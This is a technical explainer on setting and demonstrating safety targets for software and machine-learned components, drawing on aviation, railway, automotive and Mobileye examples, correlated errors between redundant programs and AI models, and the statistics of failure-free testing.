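The British approach is to keep risk **as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)**. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For the shuttle, the upper limit is one passenger death a year, and the broadly acceptable level is one per century.

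Suppose the current risk is 3 in 100,000 a year, and a better sensor would reduce it to 1 in 100,000 for ten years. The sensor would prevent about two deaths:

10,000 passengers × 10 years × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 2

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £4 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must buy the sensor at any price up to £12 million. The law sets no fixed multiplier, so choosing one takes judgement. The answer also changes over time, because an improvement that costs too much today may be cheap in five years.

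One criterion is that a new system must be **at least as good overall as the existing system**. French railway engineers call this GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*. Suppose the buses that the shuttle replaces kill one passenger per 100 million passenger-hours. The shuttle's passengers ride for 2 million hours a year, so the service may kill at most one passenger in 50 years. Because the criterion compares overall risk, the shuttle could have more door accidents than the buses if it had enough fewer collisions. The criterion depends on a good baseline, and a wholly new kind of system may have none. The positive risk balance proposed for driverless cars is a similar criterion that uses human drivers as the baseline.

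**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** is a criterion described in the European railway standard EN 50126. It starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, which in developed countries is children aged about 5 to 15. The standard puts this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵, because each person is exposed to many such systems at once. For the shuttle, this allows one passenger death in ten years. If each passenger rides for 200 hours a year, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per passenger-hour.

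| Criterion | Most passenger deaths allowed on the shuttle |
|---|---|
| ALARP | 1 a year, and fewer wherever a further reduction is reasonably practicable |
| MEM | 1 in 10 years |
| GAMAB | 1 in 50 years, with the assumed bus record |

GAMAB is the strictest here only because the assumed buses are so safe. If the buses were ten times as dangerous, GAMAB would allow one death in five years, and MEM would be stricter. MEM's advantage is a fixed limit that doesn't depend on an earlier system, but it doesn't account for the new system's benefits or the cost of making it safer.

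### Should software have a failure probability?

All these limits apply to whole systems or functions, and most modern systems contain software. Engineers have argued for decades about whether the software should have its own failure probability.

Civil aviation doesn't assign software a target failure rate. Its guideline for airborne software, DO-178C, sets how rigorous development must be according to how bad a failure would be. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the guidance as consisting of objectives, activities and evidence. By Rushby's count, the previous edition set 66 objectives for Level A, which covers software that could cause a catastrophe. Level B had 65, Level C had 57 and Level D had only 28. Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C that reaching a level doesn't imply any particular failure rate. According to the JAA, this is because it isn't feasible to assess how many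 errors, or what kinds, remain in software after testing.

The allowed probability falls from 10⁻⁵ for major failures to 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones, and the matching software levels, C and B, differ by eight objectives. Rushby pointed out that nobody has explained why meeting eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable. The step from Level B to Level A is even harder to explain, because a single, stricter kind of test coverage is supposed to make software another hundred times more reliable.

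#### The case for a number

Littlewood, like Butler and Finelli, argues that software faults are systematic but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. He concludes that software needs a failure probability as much as a relay does.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) bases his argument on what happens when engineers leave out the software's failure rate. He considers a system that fails if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate mechanical part fails. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the separate part has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

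Some engineers enter a tiny failure figure for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, to remove it from the calculation. The separate part then appears to cause nearly all the risk, so the team works to improve it. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, assuming they fail independently. That is ten times the contribution of the separate part, so the team has spent its money on the smaller risk. Under ALARP, this could mean that the team has missed a reasonably practicable way to reduce risk. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would have been enough to avoid the mistake.

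Ashmore concedes that many programs can't be quantified this way, so a standard is unlikely ever to require the method. It works best for small programs. For example, if a monitor has only a few million inputs that should trigger a shutdown, a team can test them all.

#### The case against

Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual statistical models assume a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, which isn't true of most programs. They describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails after 65,535 correct runs, when the counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. In both cases, a long clean record would have made people confident just before the failure.

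These examples show how wrong an estimate can be, but they don't show that software has no failure probability. Littlewood himself requires past use to be representative of future use, and four years without a leap day don't represent a year that has one. Daniels and Tudor accept that the models may suit a simple program with no memory of earlier runs. A vision model that handles each image separately has no such memory, so the example of the counter doesn't apply to it. The calendar example still does, because a car that has driven only through mild winters may have an excellent record and then fail in its first snowfall.

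Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, objects to claims of extremely low software failure rates because testing can't establish them in any practical time and the quality of the code doesn't justify assuming them in advance. Good teams left about one defect per 4,000 lines of code, and the best he knew of left one per 25,000. He concludes that developers should stop making such claims.

Part of his argument overstates the problem, because faults that are rarely triggered cause few failures. He cites IBM data in which a third of the reported faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use, and infers that testing might miss the faults behind a third of all failures. Littlewood reproduces the figures for nine IBM products. If we weight each group of faults in the first product by how often it causes failures, the rarest third of faults account for less than 1%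 of failures, while the most active 0.7% account for more than 40%.

Ladkin's conclusion still holds for extreme targets. One failure in 5,000 years is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If such a fault were catastrophic in an aircraft, its rate alone would be about 20 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Littlewood and Strigini agree with him that nobody can confirm such figures before a system enters service, but they draw a different lesson. In 1993 they wrote that aviation's reliance on development rigour "falls far short of providing the assurance needed". They see the lack of a credible figure as a reason to doubt the system, or to design it so that a modest reliability figure is enough.

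#### The service record

Daniels and Tudor reply that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. This is strong evidence for the process that nobody had in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini said that this kind of evidence, from very long operational use, would eventually settle the matter.

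The record covers only failures in which software departs from its requirements. In several accidents, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 after its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until there was weight on both main landing gear legs. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor regard requirements as the weak link.

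Their remedy is to state requirements in a formal language and prove mathematically that the software meets them. Tudor's company sells tools for this. The remedy is hard to apply to a vision model because nobody can write a complete formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like. The training data takes the place of that definition, and the data is always incomplete.

#### A possible bridge

Rushby develops an idea of Littlewood's that connects development rigour to probability. Instead of estimating how often a program fails, an assessor estimates the chance that it contains any fault at all:

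P(fails) = P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect)

Careful development and mathematical proof are direct evidence that a program is free of faults, so they can lower P(imperfect), the probability that it has a fault, but they can't directly lower its failure rate.

The idea is most useful when a simple monitor guards a complex program. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of the two programs, since both may fail on the same difficult inputs. Rushby reports a proof that they can instead multiply the main program's failure probability by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the main program fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has any fault, the pair fails on no more than about 1 in 10 million demands.

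The weak point is the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is an expert's degree of belief and cannot be measured directly. The method also suits only a monitor simple enough that it might be perfect, which could include a conventional obstacle detector but not a large neural network.

### What guidance on machine learning requires

Existing software guidance is poorly suited to trained models. Level A requires extra tests to show that each condition in the program's decisions can change the outcome. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of images may meet this requirement without showing whether the network can recognise a runway. Standards bodies have responded mainly by extending the requirements for rigorous development to data and training.

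In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in cars, as a supplement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers must derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, and specify and check the training and test data. They must then assemble evidence into a safety case and monitor the system after release. Developers who need a target failure rate have to derive it from the vehicle's own acceptance criterion, because the document doesn't set one rate for all models.

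In aviation, EASA issued the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal specifications. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. Its central idea is "learning assurance", a counterpart to DO-178C's levels of rigour. An applicant defines the operational design domain, shows that the data cover it, and provides evidence that the model will perform as well on new inputs as it did in testing. The aircraft system that contains the model must still meet the usual safety objectives, including 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure.

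For industry in general, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO and IEC took a more open position in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of January 2024, and then began work on a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it.
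- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional measures that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** no known set of measures is sufficient.

The class depends on the application as well as the technology. A small model with a few well-understood inputs may belong in Class I, while a deep network that interprets camera images is at best in Class II, where the developer has to show that the additional measures are enough.

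## How does a safety target become a requirement on a machine-learned model?

A safety target usually applies to a whole system over an hour, a flight or a mission. The people who train a model need a maximum error rate for the model itself, such as the share of images in which it may miss a pedestrian. To derive this rate, engineers convert the target into the model's units and decide how much of the allowed risk to assign to the model. They also have to work out how many errors it takes to cause a failure and whether errors tend to occur together. The answers to these last two questions can change the requirement by a factor of thousands, or even billions.

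### If a single error is fatal

The simplest conversion is to divide the target by the number of inputs. In the flight-control example from Butler and Finelli described earlier, a limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second becomes about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

The division is correct only if one wrong output is enough to cause a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli made this assumption when they counted the system as failed after any wrong output. The assumption is reasonable for a program whose errors corrupt its own memory, since one bad calculation can spoil all the later ones. It is too strict for a system that can tolerate a bad output and gets a fresh one a tenth of a second later.

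Suppose only three wrong outputs in a row were dangerous. If errors were independent, the limit per input would be the cube root of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is five billion times looser for the same aircraft and target. But if one error were nearly always followed by two more, the limit would again be close to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

A model is one part of a system, and the other parts can fail too, so engineers use a fault tree to divide the safety target among all the parts. The tree starts with the failure they want to prevent and works down to the events that could cause it.

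If any one of several events is enough to cause a system to fail, the probability of failure is roughly the sum of their probabilities, as long as these are small. Suppose a system is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and it fails if its camera, its computer or its model fails. An engineer might allow 2 failures in 10,000 demands each for the camera and the computer, which leaves 6 in 10,000 for the model.

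If the failure requires several independent events to occur together, their probabilities multiply. Suppose the engineer adds a radar that can do the same job and fails on 1 demand in 100. The camera, computer and model together can now be allowed to fail on 1 demand in 10, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This loosens the requirement on the model by a factor of more than 100. A tree can also contain a voting gate, which fails when some minimum number of its inputs fail.

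The method does not specify how to split the target. Engineers choose a split by judgement, then calculate from the parts to confirm that the whole system meets its target.

In aviation, these calculations normally include only hardware failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) adds an event for the trained model, with its own probability. The justification is the same as the one given earlier for λ, the chance that a fixed model gets a random input wrong.

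### A worked example: No Entry signs at an airport

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, and a neural network checks each image for a sign. A simple program then counts the images in which the network found one and decides whether to confirm the sign.

The pilots are also watching for signs, so the safety assessment rates a missing or false warning as minor. Aviation's scale allows a minor failure 10⁻³ times per flight hour. Part of this allowance must cover faults in the cockpit warning system, the braking controller and other hardware. In an earlier assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halved it because an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight. Pai keeps the resulting target, which allows the system to miss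 a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or 1 in 5,000.

The system bases its decision on only 12 images because the aircraft's motion leaves little time to collect more. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while braking. The system looks for signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to reach a decision.

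The program confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. Pai's requirement is that the network may miss a sign in no more than 10% of images. If misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of 7 or more:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. Exactly 7 misses can occur in 792 ways, so that term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for 8 to 12 misses add about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of what the target allows. The network would just meet the target at a miss rate of about 12.4%, so the limit of 10% leaves some margin.

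A target of 1 in 5,000 for the system has become a limit of 1 in 10 for the model. This means the network needs a recall of at least 90% on a representative test set, a figure developers measure anyway.

The result depends heavily on the counting rule. The same formula gives the highest tolerable miss rate for other rules:

| Images that must show the sign, out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image |
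|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.0017% |
| 7 | 8% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 1 | 49% |

The strictest rule here requires a network nearly 30,000 times better than the loosest rule does. Dmitriev and colleagues used a less precise formula and mistakenly allowed a miss rate of 19% with five sightings. By the binomial formula, that network would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

The loosest rule, under which one sighting is enough, would make a poor network acceptable, but a single mistaken sighting would then give the pilots a false warning. Pai's calculation considers only cases where a sign is present, and it assumes that nothing else in view could pass for one. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

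### If the images fail together

The 12 images are not independent, because they show the same sign in the same light within about a second. If low sun washes out the sign in one image, it will probably wash it out in the next.

In the worst case, the network either finds a given sign in every image or misses it in every image. A network with 90% recall in individual images would then miss 10% of signs entirely, giving the system a miss probability of 0.1, which is 500 times the target.

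A much smaller amount of dependence is also enough to break the target. Suppose 1 sign in 1,000 is so dirty or badly lit that the network can't find it in any image, and misses on all the other signs are independent. The system then misses a sign with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × (5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻³

This is about five times the target. A test on single images would barely reveal the problem, because the overall miss rate would rise only from 10% to 10.1%. The system could meet its target only if no more than about 1 sign in 6,700 were invisible in this way.

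Dependence can also make a system safer. A network might always miss the sign in the first four images, when the sign is small and far away, and always find it in the other eight. Its miss rate per image would be 33%, far above Pai's limit, but it would detect every sign. Meeting a limit on the average error rate per image is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be safe.

Pai concedes that the images in a series are correlated, so the binomial formula's assumption of independence doesn't hold. Pai argues that the formula only helps to set the requirements, and that engineers must then check the finished component against them on realistic image sequences. Those requirements include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a whole sequence.

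This defence of the procedure is sound, but it means that the 10% figure gives developers a target and adds little support to a safety case. Only the check on whole sequences would reveal the invisible signs, and that check has to establish a rate of 1 in 5,000, which takes far more evidence than a rate of 1 in 10.

### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

One way to reduce dependence is to use sensors that work differently. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases much of its safety argument on this idea. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents caused by sensing mistakes. The paper puts the human rate of fatal accidents at about 10⁻⁶ per hour of driving and assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer.

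They distinguished two dangerous kinds of mistake. In a miss, the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as safe, so the car doesn't respond. In a ghost, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, and the car may brake hard for no reason with another vehicle behind it.

They proposed building three sensing subsystems, each engineered separately and based on a different technology, and following the majority. The combined system then misses a danger, or reports one that isn't there, only if at least two subsystems make the same mistake.

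Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues didn't assume full independence. They assumed only that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as chance would predict:

P(A and B both fail) ≤ c × P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, any two miss it together with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the combined system misses it with probability at most 3cp². Ghosts add the same amount to the bound, for a total of 6cp².

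With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the total is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, just within the target. Each subsystem only has to meet a limit of about 10⁻⁵, so the company could validate each one separately with about 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹.

The margin for dependence is small, though. With p = 10⁻⁵, the total exceeds the target once c rises above about 1.7. If c were 100, p for each subsystem could be at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the limit when c = 1.

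The argument for a low c is that different sensors fail for different physical reasons. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble with weather but not with metal. Fog, rain and snow impair both cameras and lidars, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidars tend to detect objects that aren't there because of reflections from droplets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a car will drive slowly when fog impairs its system, which makes an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous.

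This is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but it doesn't give a value for c. Separate sensors can still depend on the same map or power supply, or on the same engineers' mistaken idea of what an obstacle looks like. When several supposedly separate channels fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Butler and Finelli had already explained why such an argument is hard to confirm, using an example of three programs that vote. Suppose each program runs once a second and gives a wrong answer on one run in a million. If the programs fail independently, the system has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in any given hour. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

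They also described a case in which two channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the rate that Mobileye's calculation needs. If the channels failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have less than a 1 in 10 chance of seeing even one, and they might conclude that the channels were independent. That rate would be 100 times the target for Mobileye's system.

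The formula squares the failure rate of each subsystem, so that term soon becomes negligible, but the rate of joint failures enters directly and has to be below the system's own target. Testing the subsystems separately does not measure this rate, so the value of c has to come from engineering knowledge of what the sensors have in common, or from a very long record of joint use.

### How Mobileye argues now

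Mobileye still relies on separate sensing, but with two subsystems. Its page *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that can drive on cameras alone and one that can drive on radar and lidar alone. A production car would combine both subsystems. According to Mobileye, the chance of missing a critical object is then the product of the two subsystems' chances of missing it. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* puts the data needed for validation at tens of thousands of hours instead of millions.

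If a car brakes whenever either of two subsystems reports an obstacle, the product of their error rates applies only to missed obstacles, while their false detections add up. The 2017 proposal kept both kinds of error low by having three subsystems vote.

A vote also doesn't work for every question. Three systems that estimate a lane's position may give three different answers, with no majority. Mobileye's investor slides propose an arrangement for such cases. A primary system gives an answer, a guardian checks whether it is valid, and a fallback supplies another answer if the guardian rejects it. A wrong result requires at least two of the three to fail. If each fails with probability ε, and the failures are again assumed to be independent, the probability of a wrong result is of the order of ε².

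Mobileye's public targets vary. *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a Mobileye text reposted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, called for a mean time between failures 1,000 times the human figure, or about 50 million hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, set the minimum at a failure interval at least as good as human statistics. They add that meeting a statistical rate is not sufficient and a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about where it draws the line. But in Transport Topics' *Mobileye CEO Shashua Expects Growth in Self-Driving Adoption*, Shashua wants an interval "much higher than human statistics" for cars whose drivers may look away from the road.

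If the system must be at least about as good as a person, a larger c is tolerable, so the argument depends less on extreme independence. The requirement to remove unreasonable risks also gives engineers a reason to look for specific shared failures, which a calculation based on averages would hide.

### What happened when programmers worked separately

Engineers once hoped that separate programming teams would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement between them would disconnect the system. Swedish railways also used the method, and signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

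In a 1986 experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether the errors really were independent. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decided from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

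Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Pairs varied widely around the average. One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed all of those too. The second program failed only 936 tests in total, so chance would have produced about 0.3 shared failures. In Mobileye's notation, c was more than 1,000 for this pair. Another pair shared one failure, where chance would have produced about 0.6.

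Some of the shared failures occurred because programmers had misunderstood the same thing. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer's precision is limited. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed every time the second did.

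Differences in training also did little to prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with other programs.

Knight and Leveson had studied one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. They thought its use where lives are at stake should wait for more evidence, but they didn't conclude that the method was useless.

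A recent repeat of the experiment supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

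Majority voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed 387 times, and a group of three that followed the majority failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

The reduction is worthwhile, but it is tiny compared with what we would expect if the programs failed independently. If we spread the 115 expected joint failures over all the pairs of programs, an average group of three should have failed about 0.3 times, but the actual figure was more than 400 times higher. An engineer could reasonably use such a vote to improve a system, but could not multiply the programs' failure rates to show that the system met a strict target.

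The two studies differ on the cause of the shared failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of them to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after an earlier experiment and did not think it caused the failures. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. In either case, using a separate team or a separate AI agent does not remove the cause.

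### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, and this works only if the checker is right when the first model is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the two models. The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they have the same error rate and always fail together. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

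If both models are wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.25, both are wrong on about 3.3% of inputs, compared with 1% under independence. The second model still catches about two-thirds of the first one's errors.

A small correlation between channels raises the probability that both fail by a much larger factor when errors are rare. If each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the correlation ρ is just 0.01, both fail with probability of about 10⁻⁷, which is 1,000 times the figure under independence, as in Butler and Finelli's case. In Mobileye's calculation, c stays below 1.7 only if ρ is less than about 7 in a million.

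Researchers have measured far higher correlations between language models. Gorbett and his colleagues asked 15 models with openly available weights to judge whether statements were true. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge the statements from each model's internal activity. With probes, the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13% to 9%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' own answers.

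Choosing a checker from a different family of models, as is usually advised, made little difference. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models being from different families.

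Other studies find the same tendency:

- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They agreed more if they came from one developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, so better models won't necessarily make better checkers of one another.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%.
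- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared an OpenAI model with three from Anthropic on 46 hard science questions. Two of the three shared wrong answers with the OpenAI model significantly more often than chance would predict. For the third, there were only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few to settle the matter.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the method misses the error because their answers are consistent, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

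These results come from language models answering questions, with error rates of several per cent or more. They don't measure how often a car's camera and radar fail together. There is more reason to expect a camera and a radar to make different errors, because they receive different physical signals, while two language models may have learned from much the same text. But the results rule out the common shortcut of treating two models as independent because different companies made them.

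### What a tolerable error rate depends on

The error rate that can be tolerated in a model depends on the architecture around it, on how strongly its errors correlate with one another and with those of its backups, and on what happens when an error gets through. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that, in automated cars, a sensing failure rate can be understood only in the context of the whole design.

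The size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the sensing system misjudges the vehicle's position by five metres, only about 3% of the distance, it may place the vehicle at the side of the road when it is really in the car's lane and the car has to start braking at once. But if the system completely fails to detect a slower car 100 metres ahead for a tenth of a second, no passenger would notice.

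In Pai's example, a miss rate of 10% is tolerable partly because the pilots are the main safeguard. If a later version of the system had to stop the aircraft by itself, and a missed sign counted as hazardous instead of minor, the target would be 10,000 times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If misses were independent from one image to the next, the highest tolerable miss rate per image would fall only from about 12% to 3%, which a better network might achieve. But even if the network never missed any other sign, no more than 1 sign in 50 million could be invisible to it in all 12 images.

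At strict targets, a developer gains little from improving the average and much more from finding the conditions in which everything fails at once. Useful requirements would limit the miss rate for whole sequences as well as for single images, with separate limits for conditions such as low sun, fog and dirty signs. For a system with backups, they would also limit how often the channels may fail together. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers already search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, because redundancy alone can fail. In one crash, a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system.

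## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare enough?

A requirement such as missing no more than 1 sign in 5,000 is useful only if developers can show that their system meets it. The most direct way is to run the system in realistic conditions and count its failures. If failures are rare, a test may find none, so developers need to know how much evidence a test without failures provides.

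### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value left satisfies

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

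After n trials without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So it takes about 3/p failure-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p.

The airport system would have to detect about 15,000 signs in a row to show that it misses no more than 1 in 5,000. Showing that its network misses the sign in no more than 1 in 10 single images would take only about 30 independent images. A reactor protection system limited to one failure per 1,000 demands needs 3,000 realistic test demands, and an aircraft function limited to one failure per billion hours needs 3 billion hours of testing.

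95% confidence means that a system whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that also depends on how likely the system was to meet it before the test.

The 3 becomes 0.7 for 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, and 4.6 for 99%. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set test distances. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) puts the confidence level in the standard's example at 67%. Raising that to 99% would make the test about four times as long.

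If testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p. If they planned to allow none and then see one, they can't just extend the test, because each extension gives a system that fails too often another chance to pass by luck. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they are designed for checking results continuously, but they rarely reduce the minimum amount of testing.

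### Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They took human driving in the United States in 2013 as their benchmark and calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show each of three things with 95% confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
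|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

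A modest improvement takes so many miles to show because chance variation in the number of deaths can easily hide it. If H is the human rate and λ the rate for the self-driving fleet, the distance needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that is safer an 80% chance of passing. If a 50% chance is enough, the 0.842 becomes 0 and the distance falls to 5 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

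The 275 million miles is a minimum. It applies only if the cars don't change during the test, they drive in the same mix of conditions as the human drivers, and nobody dies. It is also based on a fixed human death rate, although that rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

Even a good fleet could easily fail this test. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so an equally safe fleet would have a 5% chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance.

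Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. Jones is right about the time, and Waymo already has far more than 100 cars. But a test with 100,000 cars on public roads is hard to distinguish from a release. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die during the test.

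In the same exchange, Strigini accepts that cars and their surroundings keep changing. He defends the calculation because it shows what a record could prove in the best case, and even in that case many safety claims lack enough evidence.

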